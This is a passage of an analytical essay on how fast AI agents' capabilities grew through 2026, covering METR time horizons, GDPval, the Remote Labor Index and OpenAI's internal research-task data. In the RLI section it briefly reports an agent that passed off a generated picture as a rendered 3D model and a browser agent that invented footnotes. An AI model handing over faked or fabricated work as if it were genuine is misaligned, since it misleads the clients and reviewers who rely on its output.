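| 2019 to November 2025 | TH1, or TH1.1 with TH1 for the oldest models | 196 days (6.4 months) | 3.6 times |
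| Since 2023 | TH1 | 165 days (5.4 months) | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023 | TH1.1 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | TH1 | 109 days (3.6 months) | 10 times |
| Since 2024 | TH1.1 | 89 days (2.9 months) | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | TH2 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

A later start date gives a shorter doubling time on both suites, which suggests that growth really was faster after 2023. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, found the same pattern before TH1.1 existed, estimating doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025.

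The change of task suite from TH1 to TH1.1 made the recent trend look steeper. TH1.1 lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. Between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5, released 877 days apart, the horizon grew from 5.4 minutes to 138 minutes on TH1, doubling every 188 days, and from 3.5 minutes to 214 minutes on TH1.1, doubling every 148 days. METR attributes the change to new tasks drawn from a slightly different range of difficulty, and considers TH1.1 better overall.

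Doubling times measured over short periods are also more sensitive to error. From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, which has a time horizon of 40 hours, the horizon doubled 9.4 times in three and a half years, or once every 4.4 months. If the 40-hour figure is wrong by a factor of two, the doubling time changes only to 4.0 or 5.0 months. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the horizon doubled 3.5 times in 13 months, or once every 3.7 months. The same error gives anything from 2.9 to 5.2 months, a range that could be used to show either an acceleration or a slowdown.

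Uncertainty in the human times has less effect on the slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to account for failed human attempts, small numbers of people per task and guessed times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. METR may also have given the hardest tasks to its strongest contractors, a possible bias that remains untested. If so, those tasks would take an average contractor longer than their ratings suggest, the horizon estimates for the newest models would be too low, and METR would have understated the rate of growth.

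According to press accounts of the November update, task length doubled every four months on METR's original plot. That matches TH1.1 since 2023, whereas the first paper reported seven months. In January, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which is already shorter than 3.6 months, so the gap between 3.6 and seven months does not show that progress has just sped up sharply. The best summary for the years since 2023 is a doubling every three and a half to four and a half months, with no clear sign of a further change during 2026.

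### Did models reach a full day by mid-2026?

Schrittwieser's forecast very probably came true at a 50% success rate. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours on METR's central estimate in February 2026, less than five months after his post. That estimate was too uncertain to confirm the forecast by itself, but Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in May, and the uncertainty there is mostly about how far it exceeded eight hours. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 11 hours even under the strict scoring.

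The forecast was less bold than it looked in September 2025. The leading model was then GPT-5, with a TH1 horizon of two hours and 18 minutes. A seven-month doubling time from its release would have reached eight hours in late August 2026, about two months too late. On TH1.1, GPT-5's horizon is three hours and 34 minutes, and the same trend would reach eight hours in April. Even if the March correction cut GPT-5's figure by the full 20%, the date would be mid-June. Schrittwieser's forecast therefore required progress faster than the seven-month trend on TH1, but not on TH1.1, which METR later used to measure the outcome. The change of suite accounted for about a third of the doublings he needed.

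The forecast failed at the 80% success rate. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of only a little over an hour. Reports put Claude Mythos Preview's at either three hours and six minutes or about four hours. The text of METR's public tracker does not show which figure is correct, but both are at most half a working day.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Predicted success on an eight-hour task |
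|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | just over 1 h | about 56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 to 4 h | about 65% |

The last column is calculated from METR's formula, with 16 hours as the exact horizon for Claude Mythos Preview. At that horizon, the model would be expected to complete about two in three day-long tasks from the suite correctly. That meets the forecast as Schrittwieser's chart defined it, but few people would describe an employee with that record as able to work for full days.

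If GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and its 80% horizon is four to five times shorter, as it is for Claude Mythos Preview, then its 80% horizon would be eight to ten hours. An 80% horizon of a full working day would then have been reached in September 2026, a little over two months late. If the gap between the two horizons were instead as large as Claude Opus 4.6's, which is much larger, GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon would be only about four hours.

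Horizons at either success rate describe the kind of task METR tests. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. In follow-up work, it found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test scores it. For comparison, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents succeeded on 35% of the company's own four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October 2026.

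### From a working week to a working year

The step from a day to a week raises the question of how soon models might complete a year's work. A working year of 50 weeks has 2,000 hours, so the number of doublings from GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon is

\[
\log_2\frac{2000}{40}=\log_2 50\approx 5.6
\]

These doublings take about 20 months at 3.6 months each, or about 40 months at seven months each. The next table uses GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026 as its starting point and includes a working month (167 hours).

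| Doubling time | 167 hours | 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | March 2027 | January 2028 |
| 3.6 months | April 2027 | May 2028 |
| 131 days | May 2027 | September 2028 |
| 7 months | November 2027 | December 2029 |

All these dates are for a 50% success rate. If the 80% horizon is a quarter as long, it takes two more doublings to reach the same length. The 80% horizon would then reach a working year in December 2028 if it doubles every 3.6 months, or in early 2031 if it doubles every seven months.

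The starting horizon could also be wrong. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the reported horizon were 40 hours, the true value could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours, which would move the dates in the 3.6-month row by just over four months either way. In the same reanalysis, counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%, which would make those dates one to two months earlier. The choice between doubling times of 3.6 and seven months has a larger effect, changing the date for a working year by 19 months.

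Each row also assumes that the doubling time stays fixed. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting at 3.6 months, the time horizon would reach a working year in about 16 months instead of 20. If each took 10% longer than the one before, it would take about 26 months. Under the first assumption, infinitely many doublings would fit into 36 months, so it could describe a few years of speeding up but shouldn't be used to date arbitrarily long horizons.

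### The case for faster growth

The main reason to expect shorter doubling times is that AI now does some of the work of improving AI. If better models speed up research, the next model arrives sooner and speeds it up further. In late 2026, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to measure this effect. 80,000 Hours' summary of the results, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier on easily measured tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

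Part of the evidence comes from test scores for Anthropic's models, including three internal ones stronger than any the public has seen. Around October 2025, these scores began rising about twice as fast. METR ruled out more computing power as the cause. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but METR did not think these could explain why it lasted. Its best guess is that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

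Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind that guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but finds it hard to say by how much. Ajeya Cotra of METR, among those most alarmed by the findings, also asks for far more and better evidence.

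The time horizons of public models do not yet show a change of this size. Doubling the pace of progress would cut a four-month doubling time to two months, but METR's November figure is 3.6 months. Both results could still be right, since Anthropic's strongest models are not public, other companies may not have sped up as much, and faster gains in test scores need not produce the same change in time horizons. If the internal gains are real and carry over to long tasks, doubling times should shorten once comparable models are public. Another 3.6-month doubling in 2027 would suggest that AI's help is only keeping the old trend going.

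The human-relative horizon also points towards acceleration, although the human data behind it are weak.

### The case for slower growth

Part of the faster pace since 2024 may come from companies devoting a much larger share of their computing power to reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. Newsroom America credits it with much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The shift brings a large gain, but a company cannot keep raising that share. Further growth then depends on more computing power or better methods, and the doubling time could return towards seven months.

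The results from 2025 also give some reason to be cautious about forecasts of sudden jumps. Greenblatt had thought there was a reasonable case that much larger-scale reinforcement learning would bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of a little over two hours. He concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, without any very large jump. Eight-hour horizons did arrive, half a year later than the argument predicted.

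METR sees no sign of a slowdown in its data, but it cautions that small differences in early data lead to very different estimates of the level at which growth would stop. An exponential has fit the data well so far, which is some reason to expect another doubling or two but little reason to expect a sixth, which would bring the time horizon to a working year.

### Beyond the measured tasks

A year-long task would also be a different kind of task from the ones METR has used. The agent would have to decide what to work on next, respond to people whose plans change, and handle the effects of early choices months later. Lee points out that real workplaces often lack a clearly defined task, that goals change during a project, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good. Extending METR's curve to 2,000 hours would describe only tasks with a fixed goal and an automatic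 score, and it is unclear whether anyone could write one that long.

Models solved much longer software problems in 2026, as METR's chart had correctly predicted, and such problems are part of many people's jobs. Witkin therefore goes too far in arguing that METR's tasks are so unrealistic that the chart shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers. His objection is stronger for forecasts of whole occupations, because longer projects are more likely to depend on other people and on judgment. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those in Google's own data and 41 times as long as those in OpenAI's.

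Adding longer tasks to the test suites will not easily remove the uncertainty. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. At five times human speed, one attempt at a 2,000-hour task would run continuously for nearly 17 days, and METR makes six attempts per task. Timing a single person on the task would take a full working year. If the 3.6-month doubling time held, the leading models' horizon would grow tenfold in that time.

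## Blind comparisons of AI and professional work

Time horizons don't cover work like the accountant's memo, so researchers have also had people judge models' work. Two such tests gave very different results. On GDPval, the test behind the claim about experts in Schrittwieser's forecast, the best models caught up with professionals around the start of 2026. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent in October 2026 still failed almost four in five projects.

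### How GDPval works

OpenAI chose GDPval's occupations by their weight in the US economy. In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of gross domestic product, including finance, health care, manufacturing and government. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total wages among those where at least 60% of the work was digital. They used GPT-4o to label every task in the US Labor Department's occupational database as digital or not. The resulting 44 occupations, which include lawyers, nurses and software developers, together pay about $3 trillion a year in wages.

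Professionals in those occupations wrote 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. They had 14 years of experience on average, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. Each writer turned a piece of their own work into a request, added any files a colleague would need and supplied a finished version of the work. Other experts then reviewed every task at least three times. Half the tasks take a professional four hours or less, and the longest take weeks.

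One task is to email a reply to a dissatisfied customer, according to TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*. The model gets the same request as the professional and writes a reply. A grader from the same occupation then reads the request and both unlabeled replies, and picks the better one or calls a tie. Other tasks are much larger. An industrial engineer describes redesign tasks that came with measured drawings and depended on practical matters such as visibility and walking distance.

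Each comparison took graders more than an hour on average. For the main results, OpenAI used 220 of the tasks, five per occupation. Each model attempted each task three times and three graders judged every attempt, for a total of 1,980 verdicts per model. The comparison was not perfectly blind, because models have recognisable habits. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

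Two graders who judged the same work agreed only 71% of the time. Some of the disagreement is probably a matter of taste, but grading errors would also distort the scores. If there were no ties and each grader picked the worse piece 18% of the time, they would agree about 71% of the time. A model whose work is really better in 20% of cases would then score \(0.2\times0.82+0.8\times0.18\approx31\%\). Random errors pull scores towards 50%, so a weak model looks closer to parity than it is, while a model whose work is really better in half of cases still scores 50%.

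### When models reached parity

Human experts did the grading for OpenAI's first release. GPT-4o, from May 2024, won or tied 13.7% of its comparisons, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. GPT-5 won or tied 38.8%, according to CoinGeek's *Frontier AI models rival industry experts work quality*. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6%. Graders liked the look of its documents and slides, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and getting calculations right.

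Later scores are harder to compare. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, put GPT-5.2 at parity with experts and Claude Opus 4.6 probably above parity. OpenAI has since built an internal successor, GDPval v2. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own account, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on GDPval v2 than its predecessor. That gain does not show how either model compares with a professional.

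Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models from many developers, runs an adaptation of GDPval that rates models on the Elo scale used in chess. The gap between two models' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. GPT-6 Astra rated about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, so Sol's work should win about 56% of comparisons between them. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol, which suggests that Astra may just have stopped working too soon.

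OpenAI also offers an automated grader built on GPT-5. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. It did worse on strong OpenAI models, the ones most likely to match professionals, possibly because models tend to favour their own output.

The date of parity also depends on how the score treats ties. Epoch AI's default GDPval chart shows wins alone, with wins plus ties as an option. If a fifth of comparisons are ties, as in the earlier example with 100 memos, a model that wins as often as it loses has a win-or-tie rate of 60%. OpenAI's models gained about 25 points in the 15 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5, and Patwardhan and colleagues describe the models' progress as roughly linear. Extending that trend from GPT-5's release gives three dates.

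| Meaning of parity | Win-or-tie rate needed | Date on the line |
|---|---|---|
| Wins plus ties reach 50% | 50% | February 2026 |
| Wins equal losses | 60% | August 2026 |
| Wins alone reach 50% | 70% | February 2027 |

Someone who counts ties as successes would therefore declare parity a year earlier than someone who counts only wins. Actual progress was faster than the trend line. The line was still at about 46% when GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, so by Epoch's verdict the model was ahead of the trend even on the easiest definition of parity.

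### The Remote Labor Index

The *Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures whether an agent can complete a whole freelance project to a standard that a client would accept. Its creators, mainly from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, collected most of the projects by buying past work from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork. They kept 240 projects in fields such as architecture, product design, video, audio and data analysis. Each consists of a brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some very large projects raised the average to 29 hours and $633.

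In one project, a client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a marquise-cut stone instead of an emerald-cut one. The freelancer received a photo and a table of specifications, and had to deliver a 3D model and photorealistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows several agents' attempts. The ring by Anthropic's Fable 5 looks much better than earlier ones, but closer inspection shows that the prongs holding the stone are crude, and a client would not accept the ring.

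Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's, and the majority decides. The agent passes a project if its work satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's does and a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects it passes is its automation rate. The comparison isn't blind, because evaluators know which version is the freelancer's, and this may make them harder on the agent. They reached the same verdict 94% of the time, but when agents fail nearly every project, evaluators can agree that often without judging the work carefully.

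In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Some videos ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts.

By 22 October 2026, the leading score was 21.25%, according to Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm. The table converts the main scores into numbers of projects.

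| Agent | Automation rate | Projects passed out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |

The top two differ by a single project, so their order isn't meaningful. With 240 projects, a 21% score has a margin of error of about five points either way. Even the low end of that range, about 16%, is far above the 2.5% of a year earlier.

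Better models account for only part of the increase since 2025, though a client would care only about the result. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the original agents could spend up to $30 on each project. By the time of Fable 5, the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, and agents could work for up to 24 hours with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent also criticised each piece of work until it approved the work or the money ran out.

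An automated judge would have exaggerated the rise further. The Center for AI Safety built one and tuned it on older models until its overall pass rate matched that of human evaluators. On newer models, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 18.8% and 8.3%. Such a judge can miss problems like those in one GPT-5.5 project, for which the client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and pictures made from it. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, along with a malformed 3D model that had no surface textures. Anyone who opens the 3D model can see the deception, but AI agents are still poor at operating 3D software.

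### Why both tests can be right

The two tests sample different work. GDPval's tasks lead mostly to documents, spreadsheets and presentations, while RLI has many projects in 3D design, video and architecture. Suppose a model does acceptable work on 70% of written tasks and 10% of visual ones. It would score 58% on a test with four written tasks for every visual one, and 22% if the proportions were reversed. The first RLI results are consistent with a gap like this, since agents could already write reports and code charts.

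Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* gives another explanation, which is that GDPval's prompts describe the task in detail, whereas freelance briefs leave more for the worker to infer. OpenAI's data support the idea that detailed prompts help. GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI's researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find figures in the files. It is less certain that missing information explains the freelance results, because Mazeika and colleagues removed projects whose files did not contain enough information to do the work. A longer brief also wouldn't solve some problems, such as an agent delivering a corrupted video.

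The time a task takes people does not consistently predict how well AI will do it. GDPval win rates were highest on tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily on longer ones, but success on RLI did not fall as projects took people longer. Agents fail to transcribe music that a professional can transcribe quickly, yet they finish some coding projects in minutes that would take a person a day. The Center for AI Safety therefore declined to calculate a time horizon for RLI.

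GDPval and RLI also have different pass marks. A GDPval grader who sees two mediocre emails has to prefer one or call a tie, so the model can win with work that nobody would pay for. On RLI, the work must also meet a client's standard. RLI compares every attempt at a project with one freelancer's accepted work. A second freelancer with the same brief would sometimes fall short of that work, so human performance is below 100%, and an agent could match freelancers without passing every project.

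In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on both tests to correlate with real usefulness, but they think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to show that AI can take over a profession. Neither test includes work that requires talking to a client or colleague, which is a large part of many jobs that GDPval covers.

### Epoch's attempt to automate its own work

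An Epoch researcher gave agents three pieces of work that Epoch's staff had done. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each and judged whether he would use the result.

For the software task, Claude Code had to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. It produced a working site, but many of the model's predictions were far from the correct values and some features were missing. For the writing task, Claude Opus 4.5 had to turn survey data into a newsletter article. The researcher gave it about forty comments over two rounds. It fixed some problems but introduced others, and he concluded he would rather start from scratch.

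The third task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter platform Substack and Epoch's website, which takes him about two hours. Claude's browser extension struggled even to copy the text. OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, copied the main text but invented the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

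The researcher put the chance of success by the end of 2026 at 10% for the website, 5% for the article and 10% for the publishing task. The dates by which he gave AI even odds of success ranged from late 2027 to early 2029. He judged models from early 2026 by his own standards, and a more practised user might have got better results. Agents have improved a good deal since then, as the RLI scores show. The test is still useful because it included the dull parts of a job, such as the clerical work of publishing, on which the agents did worst. He found the article easier to write than the website was to build, but expected AI to take longer to master writing the article.

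### What matching an expert would require

Experts often have to work out what a client needs before starting work. GDPx, a test from the research firm SemiAnalysis, includes this step. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a finance exercise in which a fund buys about 62% of a snack company and the agent has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reported a best score of 12% across all 11 fields in early November. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken the lead. Safety filters lowered some models' scores in biology, cybersecurity and alignment, but they don't explain the failures in finance and law.

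An expert who needs information that isn't in any file asks for it. HiL-Bench, another Scale Labs test, scores agents on whether they notice that information is missing and ask useful questions. Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 led in October with about 80 points, while GPT-6 Astra had about 65. Both agents evidently manage this some of the time, but a client who can't tell whether an agent understood the brief will end up checking all of its work.

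Clients also change their minds once they see a draft. An expert can then change the part they dislike and leave the rest intact. Epoch's writing task tested this informally, and the agent failed by creating new errors while fixing old ones. GDPval and RLI both score a single submission, so they would overrate an agent that produces excellent first drafts but cannot revise them, and underrate one that gets the job right after a single comment.

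A win-or-tie rate counts a catastrophic failure the same as a narrow loss, though rare mistakes can do more harm than all the good work is worth. OpenAI had experts re-examine comparisons that GPT-5 lost, and they rated about 3% of the losing deliverables catastrophic, with faults such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. GPT-5 lost about 61% of comparisons, so close to 2% of all its deliverables were catastrophic. A professional who did one such task each workday and erred that often would cause a catastrophe about every ten weeks.

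Tests of this size cannot rule out such errors. If a model completed all 220 GDPval tasks without a catastrophic error, its true rate of such errors could still be as high as one in 73, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 tasks without a catastrophic error.

Until error rates are that low, someone has to check the work, and checking uses up most of the time saved. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate the expected time for an expert who tries the model once and redoes the task if the result is not good enough:

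\[
T=M+R+(1-w)H
\]

Here \(M\) is the model's running time, \(R\) the time to review its work, \(w\) its win rate and \(H\) the time the expert needs to do the task alone. On average, \(H\) was 404 minutes and \(R\) was 109. GPT-5 was about 90 times faster than the experts, so \(M\) was four or five minutes. With a win rate of 39%, the total is about 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. If the win rate were 70%, the total would fall to about 235 minutes, a large gain in productivity but still more than half the time the expert needs alone.

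Experts also produce consistent results. OpenAI says that on a test of analysing spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly in all five attempts and was wrong at least once on the rest.

Inconsistency does the most damage in long projects because the chances of getting each step right are multiplied together, as they were over the accountant's eight steps. In a building project, the measurements feed the floor plan, the plan feeds the 3D model, and so on. An agent that gets each of twenty such steps right 90% of the time completes the whole project only about 12% of the time (\(0.9^{20}\)), assuming failures are independent.

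In practice, an agent's failures tend to cluster in the projects it finds hard. If it gets 98% of steps right in half of the projects and 82% in the other half, it still averages 90% but completes about 34% of the projects. An agent with a low average success rate can therefore still do fairly well on some projects.

Correcting errors helps even more. If the agent fixes a share \(c\) of its mistakes before they affect the next step, its chance of success becomes \((0.9+0.1c)^{20}\). Fixing half of them raises it from 12% to 36%, and fixing nine in ten raises it to 82%. A modest improvement in checking can therefore look like a sudden jump in ability.

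Some of the recent progress comes from checking work before it is submitted. The Center for AI Safety says that its critic agent improved results on RLI. OpenAI told GPT-5 to inspect its files before submitting them, which raised its win rate by five percentage points and cut serious formatting errors in PowerPoint files from 86% to 64%. The remaining errors show that checking has limits, since an agent can repair only the mistakes it recognises. For example, a critic that cannot use 3D software will approve the fake bathroom picture, as the automated judge might.

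### Did one model match experts by the end of 2026?

Schrittwieser's claim probably came true on GDPval, the test he based it on. GPT-5.2 reached parity a full year before his deadline, and stronger models followed. The professionals who reviewed the tasks rated them 4.4 out of 5 for how well they represent their occupation, so the tasks resemble real work.

The evidence for "many industries" is weaker. In 2025, the best models were close to parity in government, retail and wholesale trade, while in some other sectors every model did badly. The weaker sectors have probably caught up somewhat, because AI seems to improve across many kinds of work at once. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on over 6,000 text-based tasks. They found gradual, broad progress and little sign of sudden jumps in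 a few areas.

The claim fails if matching experts means delivering what a client orders. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 51 of 240 RLI projects in October 2026, and it would still fail most of them even if that number doubled by the end of December. *Agents' Last Exam*, a test of professional work in 55 sub-industries, gives a higher figure but supports the same conclusion. The best agent listed by Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, earned 77% with partial credit but fully completed only 46% of the 122 tasks.

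Most people would take Schrittwieser's phrase "the performance of human experts" to include complete projects, not just well-specified parts of them. On that reading, he was wrong about 2026. By then, the firm with the ledger could reasonably have an agent draft its memo, but it would still need an accountant to decide what the memo should cover and whether to trust it.

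## Measurements of AI at work inside companies

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index use tasks written or selected for a test. AI companies also have records of what their own staff ask agents to do every day and how often the agents succeed. In late 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released some of this evidence. It covers real work, including unclear requests and broken tools, but the companies decide what to publish.

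### OpenAI's agents on OpenAI's research

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published its second study of how well agents do the tasks its researchers give them. OpenAI estimates that agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

These are estimates because nobody scored the work against a fixed test or timed a person doing it. In its first study, from September, OpenAI used an AI agent, called an agentic classifier, to judge whether other agents succeeded, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably take. OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

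Uncertain outcomes are probably most common in work that requires a lot of judgment, so leaving them out could change the result considerably. Suppose the classifier labels the outcomes of 40 out of 100 tasks as uncertain, and agents succeeded on 46% of the other 60. The true success rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 28% to 68%.

The September study also counted tasks as successes when a researcher had helped. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November rates are for tasks that agents complete on their own, which is closer to what Schrittwieser meant by "autonomously". By that standard, agents still failed about two thirds of OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. Four months after his deadline, they therefore could not complete a full day of this work even half the time.

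OpenAI nevertheless announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both claims can be true, because the definition doesn't specify a success rate and allows people to help.

Success also varies widely with the type of work. Most of the rates below come from OpenAI's own summary, but those for technical questions and for environments come from the technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

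| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives a broader breakdown for August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Agents did best at reading, watching and explaining, and worst at building things that other systems depend on, despite their high scores on coding tests.

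The variation makes the rise since March harder to interpret. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the rise may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Suppose agents had only two jobs, monitoring training runs and writing the code that runs finished models. If tasks were split evenly between the two, agents would succeed 52% of the time. If monitoring grew to 70% of the tasks, the success rate would rise to 63% without any improvement in the agents.

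OpenAI's September data show a shift of this kind. Researchers used agents more for every type of work between January and August, and the increases were especially notable in technical help and monitoring, which have the two highest success rates in the table. But in the two-job example, monitoring's share would have to grow by about 43 percentage points to explain a rise in the success rate from 23% to 46%. Researchers also delegated more high-level work, which probably lowered the success rate. The agents have almost certainly improved, but the published figures can't show by how much.

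### Who supplied the ideas

An agent can complete assigned tasks without being able to decide what is worth trying, so OpenAI asked researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. The researchers responsible for GPT-6 Astra's pre-training (the first stage of training) said that every idea they considered central came from people. Models helped implement those ideas.

Their account of GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on the same day as the study, was different. Infobae reports that some pre-training researchers had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had come up with the main idea alone, but the idea only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. The researchers in safety monitoring and in post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after pre-training, still attributed every idea they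 named to people.

These accounts depend on memory, and someone who discusses an idea with an agent for a week may forget who suggested what. But they agree with OpenAI's usage records, in which high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output. The change that made a researcher's idea work comes closest in the study to an AI discovery under the looser standard, which requires the AI to supply the decisive idea.

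Some of the researchers said that agents lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone uses it on a larger scale. One pre-training specialist claimed to be better than the agents at telling which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence this advantage would last.

### How far real work lags behind the benchmarks

Google published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. The chart covers only one period, so it can't show a trend.

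In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses data from Google and OpenAI to argue that influential forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

He compares these figures with the horizons that METR's chart would imply. He estimates those horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Among the models METR has measured, a gain of about five ECI points corresponds to a doubling of the 80% horizon. The benchmark-based estimates are roughly six hours for Google, 41 times as long as its figure above, and roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long.

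OpenAI's reported success rates imply less than 16 minutes. Naam adjusted them upwards because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and the agents' tools sometimes fail. He says this uncertainty does not change his conclusions much.

We can roughly check his argument by fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two success rates for each month. The calculation below uses the geometric midpoint of each time range, so two-to-four-hour tasks count as two hours and 50 minutes, and four-to-eight-hour tasks as five hours and 40 minutes.

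| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since his figure includes an adjustment and this one doesn't. Such adjustments can make a large difference. If 10% of the tasks were impossible and we counted only the rest, the October 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to 26. If 30% were impossible, it would rise to 77 minutes, which is still only about a seventh of the nine hours implied by the benchmarks. Naam is therefore right that faulty tasks can't explain the whole gap.

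Naam's choice of an 80% success rate has more effect on his second claim, that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. The table shows a similar result at 80%, but at 50% the horizon doubled every five months, only somewhat slower than the 3.6-month doubling time METR reported in November.

The two horizons grew at different rates because the fitted curve became flatter. Success improved more on the longer tasks, so the 50% horizon rose a lot while the agents' reliability on very short tasks stayed almost unchanged. The 80% figures here come from extending the curve to tasks about ten times shorter than any in the two ranges. OpenAI groups tasks into several ranges of length, so Naam may not have had to extrapolate as far.

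The 80% figure matters more to an employer, but the 50% horizon is better for testing whether METR's trend holds in real work because it is close to the length of tasks that OpenAI measured. GPT-6 Astra's reported 50% horizon of 40 hours is about 18 times the two hours and 13 minutes in the table, which is a large gap but smaller than Naam's.

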